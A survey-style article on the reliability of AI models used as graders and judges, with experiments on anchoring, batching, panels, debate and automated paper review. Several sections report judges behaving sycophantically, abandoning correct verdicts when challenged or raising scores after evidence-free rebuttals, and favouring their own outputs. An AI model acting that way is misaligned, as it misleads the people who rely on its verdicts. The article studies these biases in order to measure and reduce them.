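The first three judges agreed more readily when the question was about a speaker rather than a statement, whether or not the speaker was right. Their ability to tell true from false hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for judges with worked examples, is 1.11 for statements and 1.13 for speakers. Mistral's is 1.47 for statements and 1.48 for speakers.

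The shift that Rabbani and colleagues call sycophantic may have a simpler explanation. The statement version presents an answer as "the correct answer", so a judge could reject it because it is incomplete or because other answers are also right. Asking whether a speaker is correct sets a lower standard. Separating the effect of politeness towards a speaker from the effect of this difference in meaning would require an experiment that holds both versions to the same standard.

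The researchers then challenged only the judge's correct verdicts, telling it that its previous answer was incorrect and asking it to reevaluate. Accuracy could therefore only fall, and it fell a lot. GPT-4o mini kept about 20% of its correct verdicts on statements and 35% of those on speakers. The researchers state in a section heading that conversational framing reduces robustness, but four of the five judges kept a larger share of their correct verdicts when the question was about a speaker than about a statement. The fifth, Mistral, kept a slightly smaller share. All five are small models, and most have successors.

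Rabbani and colleagues argue that a judge should hold its position or ask for a justification when an objection contains no evidence. This is sensible for facts but needs an exception for rubrics, where the person in charge may be supplying a rule the judge didn't have.

### Appeals and author rebuttals

Most automated graders never receive an objection, but they would if their verdicts could be appealed. For example, a moderation service might let users contest a decision, and a conference might show its AI reviewers the authors' replies.

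Whether appeals do more good than harm depends on who appeals. Suppose a judge fails 400 of 1,000 students' answers, 60 of them wrongly. If all 400 students appeal and the judge changes its verdicts at the rates Kim and Khashabi found for full rebuttals, it corrects 40 wrong failures but also passes 154 answers that deserved to fail. If only 50 of the wrongly failed students and 20 of the others appeal, it corrects 33 wrong failures and passes 9 answers that deserved to fail. Appeals help in the second case because most of the contested verdicts are wrong. A fee or a limit on the number of appeals could raise the share of appeals that are justified, if students can tell when they are right.

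Students also have no reason to appeal an undeserved pass. Appeals therefore raise the pass rate even when they make individual verdicts more accurate, and the new rate is not comparable with one from before the appeals.

Human reviewers provide a useful comparison. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined reviews from 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Precise replies backed by evidence were most strongly associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive ones had little effect. The study estimates that about 20% of accepted papers benefited from higher scores after a rebuttal. Human reviewers were subject to social influence too, since the other reviewers' ratings were among the best predictors of a changed score.

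AI reviewers may be less selective. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that confident replies without new evidence raised Gemini 2.5's and GPT-5.1's scores for 100 ICLR papers by an average of 0.53 points out of 10, and lowered none. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttal rounds and suggested sycophancy as a possible cause.

An appeal is usually written in the first person, which may itself help the person appealing. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton gave four models Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack and asked whose behaviour was more problematic. The models chose the attacker 66.7% of the time when the transcript showed usernames, and 58.5% when an otherwise identical transcript labelled the attacker "Me". The drop was about 20 points for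 Llama 3.1 8B but only 2 for GPT-4.1 mini. All four models are small or older, but replacing "I" and "Me" with neutral labels such as "Speaker A" is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

### Judging the argument in a fresh prompt

Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. For an appeal, the new prompt would contain the question, the full rubric, the student's answer and the argument. It would leave out the first verdict and who made the argument.

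In the ball question, the prompt could include the note "One argument is that a ball that has stopped has no acceleration" and ask the judge to check it against the reference answer before giving a verdict. The note about units would work the same way, since a judge with the full rubric can confirm that a unit isn't required without trusting the person who said so. If someone claims in an appeal that the rubric has changed, the software should get the new rubric from the teacher and not from the message.

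Showing only one side's argument could still bias the verdict. A researcher can add the best argument for the opposite verdict and run the prompt with the arguments in both orders. If the verdict depends on the order, a person should decide. This setup is close to Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison, so it probably reduces the problem without removing it. A judge that is right 90% of the time could still lose accuracy if it reconsidered every verdict this way.

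As another safeguard, Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a substantive error in its first evaluation before it can change the verdict. They did not test this. For the missing unit, the judge could point to the rubric rule it had misapplied. It should find no such error for the claim that a ball at rest can't be accelerating. The requirement might not be enough on its own, because a model that always has an explanation after giving in could also make up an error.

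Before allowing appeals, a developer can use answers that people have already graded to measure how often the judge reverses right verdicts and how often it reverses wrong ones. The test needs objections to both kinds of verdict, and a neutral request to reconsider as a control. The developer can then compare the break-even point with the judge's accuracy on the verdicts that people actually contest to see whether appeals are likely to help. If they aren't, the judge can still use the objections to select cases for a human grader, without changing any verdict itself.

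## Earlier scores and the model's own work in the conversation

A fresh prompt for an appeal leaves out the first verdict because a verdict in the context can influence the next one even if nobody argues for it. Judgments are *independent* if the verdict on an item doesn't depend on other verdicts in the context that carry no information about that item:

P(verdict | item, rubric, earlier verdicts) = P(verdict | item, rubric)

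In the ball question, a student's answer should get the same grade whether the judge has just passed or failed nine other students. But if a careful teacher has already graded the same answer, that grade is evidence, and the judge can reasonably consider it.

Dependence between verdicts also makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers in conversations of 20, and verdicts within a conversation have a correlation of 0.05 because the judge drifts towards strictness or leniency. The variance of the pass rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what it would be for independent verdicts, so the 1,000 grades give an estimate about as precise as 513 independent grades would.

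### A random earlier score

*Anchoring* occurs when a number or verdict already in view pulls a later judgment toward it. In the classic experiment on people, those who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for the same effect in LLM judges. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of competent but unexceptional quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

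- The judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prompt added that the text was a revision, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a "prior score" that software had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

The texts never changed. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 calls in total. The table compares the third condition with the first:

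| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

The last two models hardly reacted, and their changes in acceptance could be due to chance. Size doesn't explain this, since the smallest Llama model reacted much more than the other two. Temperature made no clear difference. Code review was the least affected task, with an average drop of 0.05 points compared with about 0.3 for the other three.

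The thousands of calls measure the effect on these 20 texts very precisely, but 20 texts are a small sample. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's average runs from −1.14 to −0.25, so the average depends heavily on which texts were in the set. All the best-known models in the table have successors.

### Is it the number?

The third condition added an attempt number as well as a prior score. That score was always below the pass mark, so the prompt implied that someone had already rejected the text. Showing an irrelevant number in the same place would have helped separate these influences, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not include that control. They also tested no high prior scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier 5 makes a judge lenient.

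On one creative-writing text that had shown a large effect, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision and 4.36 with the prior score. Its token probabilities showed that the chance of the score beginning with "4" rose from 7% to almost 100%. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-4.1 reacted to the presence of an earlier failing score rather than its size. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the two larger Llama models didn't show it.

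But GPT-4.1 behaved differently on another text, a summary that the researchers used to test remedies, where each extra point of prior score raised its own score by about 0.27 points. Its average was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with prior scores that averaged 2.48. A weighted average of 27% prior score and 73% GPT-4.1's score without metadata would be 3.77, close to the actual 3.82. So GPT-4.1 seems to have partly averaged the prior score with its own assessment on this text, but marked the other text down simply for having failed before.

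Neither remedy reduced the drop in GPT-4.1's score for that summary. Asking it to analyse each criterion before scoring widened the drop from 0.43 to 0.63. When it was told to disregard prior scores and revision metadata, the size of the number no longer affected its score, but the drop was still 0.46. Both instructions also raised its score when there was no metadata, so a larger drop didn't necessarily mean a score further from the original 4.25. With the metadata present, GPT-4.1 gave the summary an average of 4.04 when warned and 3.82 when not.

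### Wrong earlier labels

In a second test, Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the samples into three classes, and an older classifier based on Llama 3 8B had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then classified all 441, with and without metadata that contained a wrong earlier label. For the 222 errors, the wrong label was the one the older classifier had given.

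| GPT-4.1's result | No metadata | Wrong earlier label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors corrected, of 222 | 48 | 25 |
| Right labels on the rest, of 219 | 167 | 150 |

The paper reports that the metadata "blocks 48% of error corrections", meaning that corrections fell from 48 to 25. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 samples correctly on its own, but it repeated the wrong label it had been shown for 17 of them (10.18%). Mentioning only a revision did not reduce corrections, so most of the harm here probably came from the label.

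The warning worked better on this task. GPT-4.1 got 163 of the 219 right with or without the wrong label, although it still corrected fewer of the classifier's errors, 50 instead of 66. Since the same warning had failed on the summary, a developer can't assume it will work elsewhere.

GPT-4.1 was also a poor judge of these samples. Without any metadata, it matched the human label on 215 of 441, slightly fewer than the classifier it was checking. A judge this inaccurate has more reason to rely on an earlier label, so a judge that is better at the task might be less influenced by one.

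### When the earlier score is worth having

Both tests used earlier verdicts that were random or wrong. In practice, an earlier verdict usually contains some information, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that showing people earlier scores can improve their calibration when individual ratings are noisy. If an old and a new score are independent, unbiased measurements of the same text, the most accurate average gives the old score this weight:

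weight of old score = error variance of new score / (error variance of old score + error variance of new score)

A judge should give a random number no weight. GPT-4.1 seems to have given it a weight of 27% on the summary, which would be right for an earlier score with about 2.7 times the error variance of GPT-4.1's own score. A judge that gives every earlier score this weight will be more accurate in some systems and less accurate in others.

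Software can do the averaging better by getting the new score from a prompt that leaves out the old one, then combining the two with weights a researcher has estimated from human-graded answers. This uses the information in the old score and keeps the second judgment independent. If the judge sees the old score, it may just repeat it, and the agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

If an earlier grader wrote "no direction given" and the student has since revised the answer, the judge may need that comment to check the correction, but it doesn't need the earlier score. Graded answers to other questions can serve as reference points, as worked examples do. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) includes a judge prompt that uses an earlier graded example this way.

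### Many answers in one conversation

Grading many answers in one conversation can save money because the provider may store and reuse the shared part of the prompt. Few studies directly compare this with grading each answer on its own. The largest, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which now have successors.

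The models judged 63 items, either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments of other items. The earlier verdicts were all accurate, and 90%, 50% or 10% of them were "yes", depending on the version. Each model judged each item ten times in each version. The majority verdict with history differed from the majority verdict without it in 15.3% of cases (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Chance can explain only a small part of this, because in nearly 90% of cases the judge gave the same verdict in all the readable runs without history.

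Conversation history seems to have made the judges more lenient on average, whatever their earlier verdicts were. By Temkit's formula, the share of "no" verdicts fell by 11 points after a mostly negative history, 10 after a balanced one and 5 after a mostly positive one. On code review, GPT-4.1 Nano had a 13% probability of starting its reply with "Yes" when there was no history, and this rose after both mostly positive and mostly negative histories. The probability also rose in both cases for Llama 3.2 3B. These results conflict with Temkit's interpretation that the judges followed their own earlier verdicts, with an additional drift towards "no".

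That could have been an improvement. A third of the code samples were meant to be clearly good, so a 13% probability of "Yes" suggests that GPT-4.1 Nano was too strict without history. Seeing accurate earlier verdicts may have corrected its threshold for answering "Yes". The study measures changes in verdicts, not their accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the verdicts improved.

Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty. Fifty general-knowledge questions had a much smaller effect on the two models that received them, so the earlier judgments mattered more than the length of the conversation. The effect of earlier judgments was about twice as large on items where the model's verdicts had been most divided without history.

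Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items instead of sorting them. Its evidence comes from conversations in which three models judged the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last. "No" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%, which the paper describes as drift. But an unbiased judge would show a similar rise, because the items got worse. Random order is still a sensible precaution when comparing two systems, because it prevents one system's answers from always coming after the other's.

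A related method puts several answers in one prompt so that the judge can compare them before judging any of them. *BatchEval* (2024) describes versions in which the judge analyses all the answers, sometimes ranks them, and then scores them. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, cites evidence that judging several items at once often lowers performance, while *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites three studies in which it made judgments more reliable. Seeing the answers together is useful if a researcher wants a ranking, but a student's grade that has to reflect a fixed standard shouldn't depend on which other answers were in the batch.

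### Many criteria in one call

A rubric with ten criteria poses a similar choice. The judge can assess all ten in one call, or software can make ten calls with one criterion each. There is more direct evidence here. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, using up to ten criteria for each. The first two columns of figures show how often the methods gave the same verdicts. The last two show agreement with GPT-4.1, a stronger judge but not ground truth:

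| Judge | Same verdict, per criterion | Same verdict on every criterion | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate calls | Agreement with GPT-4.1, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81.9% | 22% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.4% | 34% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7% | 36% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% | 70.2% | 72.6% |

Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so the differences aren't just noise. Verdicts also changed when the researchers reordered the criteria or added irrelevant ones. But separate calls were not clearly more accurate, since the two smallest judges agreed more with GPT-4.1 when they saw all the criteria together. A related criterion can clarify another one for a judge. The researchers trained judges to reproduce their separate verdicts in a single call, which makes them more consistent but preserves any mistakes in those verdicts.

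*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found stronger evidence for separate calls. Judging all criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Repeated verdicts also agreed with each other less in seven of the eight. Qwen 2.5 3B became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first and middle parts of the list, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

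*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers the newest models. It ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways in September 2026, on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. Its main conclusions, about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers, were the same for both methods. That is reassuring for average results, but individual verdicts may still have changed. The paper also reports that separate calls raise the cost by far less than the number of criteria would suggest.

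One argument for separate calls is the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. People are prone to it too, and LLM judges don't seem to be worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly the scores for different traits of an essay moved together, beyond what the essay's overall quality would explain. The median for LLM judges was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

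Separate calls are the safer default for a small judge. With a strong judge, a researcher can run both methods on a few hundred human-graded criteria to see whether the difference justifies the cost.

### Text that resembles the judge's own

A model can review its own work too favourably because the text resembles what it would write, and also because the text may appear in one of its own earlier turns. Moving the text to a new conversation removes the second cause but not the first.

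*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a similar model wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), each of eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, including those whose answers ranked among the worst, and knowing which model had written an answer didn't explain the preference.

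Comparison with other judges helps separate bias from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simpler measurements can confuse the two, because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they really are better. In *UDA* (2025), which compared judges on Arena-Hard, self-preference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers.

Models may favour their own writing because they recognise it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Familiarity may also be a cause. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges favour text that fits their learned patterns, whoever wrote it. That would explain why using a different model as the judge doesn't always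 remove the bias.

A simpler problem is that a model accepts errors that match its own beliefs. A model that thinks a ball has no acceleration at the top of its flight will write that answer, and will also mark it correct when another conversation presents it as a student's work. Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this.

### The self-correction blind spot

The effect of the model's own turn is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can put identical text in either role. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with errors in arithmetic, school mathematics and longer reasoning. It placed a wrong answer either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model asked about 1 + 1 might correct "The answer is 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply.

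Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. This figure is the relative drop in the correction rate when errors are in the model's own reply instead of the user's message, not the share of its own errors that a model misses. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and has a blind spot of 64.5% corrects about 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

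The likely cause is that ordinary training conversations contain almost no examples of a model correcting itself midway, whereas the data for reasoning models contains many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct such errors but often didn't. Models with built-in reasoning showed little or no blind spot. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-14B still reached the right answer in 12% of cases with reasoning off and 84% with it on. Many current models reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is probably far too high for them.

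The result is also limited as evidence about reviewing, because the model was still writing the reply that contained the error and nobody had asked it to check anything. In a same-session review, the work is finished and the user has asked the model to find faults. That request may have much of the effect that "Wait" had in the experiment.

Tsui's test with the models' natural mistakes supports this caution. When errors that the models had made and left uncorrected were moved from the model's own turn to the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

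### Review in the same session or a new one

The best reason to review work in the same session is that the conversation shows what the work is for. Suppose a user has told the model that a program will only receive dates from one year. A reviewer in the same session has that explanation for why the code ignores leap years, while one in a new session may report the omission as a bug. The new reviewer could also overlook a real fault, such as a missing feature that the user asked for.

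The closest test is by Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each of which received five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of findings that match a planted error and the share of planted errors found. These are averages for each piece of work:

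| Review | Planted errors found, of 5 | Other findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Same session | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that review in a new session was better than review in the same session, based on the first of three runs. Song later withdrew that conclusion. F1 for the new session was 37.2% in the first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and the remaining difference from a single same-session review could easily be due to chance. The updated figures leave out one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. If that run is included, the new session's advantage becomes statistically significant again.

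The review in a new session did beat a second review in the same session, which found fewer planted errors and reported more problems that had not been planted. But this comparison is also flawed, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews were in English, while the software matched all findings against Korean error descriptions.

The table also shows no benefit from giving the reviewer the original request. A new session with the request scored almost 5 points lower than one without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a follow-up with other models as reviewers, in which withholding the request raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. The paper did not test these differences for significance.

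These experiments weren't designed to show the value of context, however. A reviewer can spot a wrong number or a contradiction without knowing what the user wanted. On errors about the environment where the work would be used, the same-session review found 18%, compared with 13% for the new session. We would expect a difference in this direction if context helps, but the gap is small and Song did not test it. The "other findings" may include real faults that nobody had planted. The planted errors also weren't mistakes the model had made and then missed, which are the kind a fresh look is supposed to catch.

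When starting a new session for a review, the user can write down the requirements that affect correctness and leave out the drafts, justifications and earlier verdicts. This may lose less than it seems to, since some models drop their earlier reasoning between turns anyway. A developer could also run one review with only the work, to look for errors and contradictions, and another that checks it against the requirements. For graded answers, the requirements always have to include the full rubric.

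## Panels, debate and repeated rounds of judging

A review in a new session provides a second opinion. Researchers also use software to collect many more opinions in four ways: they sample the same judge several times, average the verdicts of different judges, ask a judge to reconsider its own verdict, or let judges or debaters exchange arguments before a decision. These procedures remove different errors, so a researcher has to know which errors a judge makes before choosing a procedure.

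### What a second verdict can fix

In the ball question, a judge that hasn't seen the rubric always fails 25 correct answers out of 100 because they leave out the unit. Suppose it also has a random 10% chance of misjudging each of the other 75 answers in each run. One run then gets 67.5 verdicts right on average, a majority vote of three runs gets 72.9, and a majority vote of nine gets 74.9. More runs can't raise the average above 75, because the judge makes the same mistake about units every time.

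A panel of three different judges can correct the mistake by majority vote if at least two of them don't require a unit. Otherwise, the panel marks all 25 answers wrong, as the single judge did.

A judge that reconsiders its verdict can catch a slip, such as mistaking "upwards" for "downwards", but it can't apply a rule it was never given. When three judges exchange arguments, one that notices the question doesn't require a unit may convince the other two, which could have outvoted it in a simple vote. Bad arguments can spread the same way, and judges that have read each other's arguments no longer give independent verdicts.

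### Effective votes

Suppose the errors of n judges have the same variance, σ², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the same factor that reduced 1,000 grades to 513 in the last section's example. A panel of n judges counts as n votes when ρ = 0 and as one vote when ρ = 1. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.44, three judges count as 1.6 votes, nine as 2.0, and a hundred as 2.2. Repeated runs of one judge usually have a much higher correlation. If it is 0.9, nine runs count as 1.1 votes.

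The formula covers only errors that vary between items. If every judge scores every answer 0.3 points too high, this bias doesn't affect the correlation, and the panel's average is still 0.3 points too high.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using four tests. In three of the tests, the judges decided how two short texts relate, for example whether one implies or contradicts the other. Each of these three had 1,000 items, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The fourth test used 1,000 pairs of replies from RewardBench. Kohli marked each verdict as right or wrong, correlated the errors of each of the 36 pairs of judges, and put the average correlation into the formula.

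| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. More sophisticated ways of combining the real judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real and simulated accuracy, except for one unstable method that helped on one test and hurt on another.

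The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all four tests, but a researcher needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel can therefore beat one particular judge and still lose to the best one, which helps reconcile this result with *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge.

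Part of the correlation comes from the items rather than the judges, because any rater has a high chance of disagreeing with the majority on items where people are nearly evenly split. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The draws were independent, so shared human mistakes can't explain why the figure is below ten. A fair target for nine judges is therefore roughly four to six effective votes, and the models' two is well short of that.

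Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for models from the same company to 0.39 for models from different ones. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would make their errors more varied. Newer versions of the best-known models may also have different correlations.

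On MNLI, the nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9%), compared with an error rate of 37% on the items where at least one judge disagreed. Disagreement is therefore still a useful warning sign, though unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. A panel can also expose a faulty judge. DeShong and colleagues found that one of their five judges reported invented facts in answers where the other four reported none.

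Panels may be more useful for averaging scores than for voting on labels, because an average can reflect small differences that a vote discards. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, averaging three judges' scores reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%.

### A median is easier to agree with than a person

Researchers often test judges and panels against a *pooled label*, such as the median of several people's ratings. A median is less noisy than a single rating, so a judge can look better than a person when its agreement with the median is compared with two people's agreement with each other.

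In November 2026, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters in software engineering. They compared each human rater with the median of the other raters, which gives people nearly the same target as the judge. In one of their datasets, six people had rated how well 400 commit messages (notes that accompany a change to a program) explained the reason for the change. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

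| Comparison | All 400 messages | The 200 most disputed |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Each person with the median of the others | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.75 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 looks better than people in the first comparison. It is slightly worse overall than the matched baseline, and its lead over that baseline on disputed messages could be due to chance.

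The way researchers select disputed items can also give a judge a misleading lead over human raters. On the most disputed summaries of program code, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43 on how adequately they covered the code. As a check, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the two remaining raters disagreed. The person's apparent lead over those two raters was 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30. Choosing items because two people disagree on them guarantees low agreement between those two, so almost any third rater looks good in comparison.

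Newer models and multi-agent systems also fell short of people. CodeVisionary has several agents write separate reports with scores and then negotiate a shared score. SE-Jury combines independent verdicts from several judging strategies. Both ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows agreement with the pooled labels:

| Judge | Adequacy of summary, Java | Adequacy of summary, Python | Message says what changed | Message says why |
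|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched human baseline | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Best judge in the original study | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| SE-Jury | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.04 |

Surprisingly, models released years after GPT-4 do no better on most of these measures. The set-up may partly explain this. He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best for the original judges, and other prompts might suit the newer models better. Alpha also falls if a judge is consistently stricter than people, which a researcher could correct by calibrating its scores. All three frontier models already have successors.

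### Judges that negotiate

The same study compares the two multi-agent systems with GPT-5.4 mini working alone. Its measure, *human-ceiling agreement*, is 0 for a judge that draws scores at random from the overall human distribution and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to each other. The measure gives more weight to items on which people agree.

| Task | GPT-5.4 mini alone | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
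|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summary, Java | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Adequacy of summary, Python | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Conciseness of summary, Java | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.97 |
| Conciseness of summary, Python | 0.12 | 0.49 | −0.69 |
| Fluency of summary, Java | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Fluency of summary, Python | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Message says what changed | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Message says why | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
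| Readability of code | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

CodeVisionary scored higher than the single judge on six of the nine tasks, but the 95% intervals are clearly separate only for its two gains on conciseness. SE-Jury scored higher than the single judge on four tasks, but it scored lower on the three where the difference was clearest. The experiment did not include a version of CodeVisionary without negotiation, so the gains on conciseness could come from writing several reports rather than from discussing them. Negotiation also took more than ten rounds of interaction per item in this implementation.

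The main danger when judges discuss cases with each other is *conformity*, where they adopt a shared answer without good reason. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time. If they instead discuss each case and always follow whoever spoke first, they are always unanimous but right only 80% of the time. The discussion has removed both the panel's gain in accuracy and the disagreement that would have revealed doubtful cases.

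Debate has a similar weakness. Two models argue for opposite verdicts, and a judge decides between them. This can help a judge that has overlooked evidence, but the earlier experiments on disputed verdicts show that persuasive arguments overturn right verdicts as well as wrong ones. Each judge's verdict is therefore worth recording before any discussion, so that researchers can check which verdicts the discussion changed.

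### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Automated review of scientific papers can combine nearly all these methods. A reviewer model can read example reviews, reconsider its own review, merge several reviews into one, and respond to the authors.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the first version of a system that generates and reviews machine-learning papers. To review papers, GPT-4o used one example review, five rounds of reflection and five combined reviews. It matched 70% of the ICLR conference's decisions on 500 submitted papers, but rejecting every paper would have matched 59%. It rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Reflection and the example helped, while combining reviews made little difference.

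Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, retested the parts with o4-mini. The last column in the table below is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer classified correctly, calculated from the two error rates. The paper's figures for balanced accuracy differ by up to five points because they come from a random subsample.

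| Version | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 15% | 45% | 70% |
| One round of reflection | 16% | 47% | 68.5% |
| Two rounds of reflection | 18% | 39% | 71.5% |
| One example review | 15% | 47% | 69% |
| Two example reviews | 21% | 44% | 67.5% |
| Three reviews combined | 15% | 43% | 71% |
| Five reviews combined | 9% | 42% | 74.5% |
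| Told to reject when uncertain | 41% | 18% | 70.5% |
| Told to accept when uncertain | 0% | 88% | 56% |

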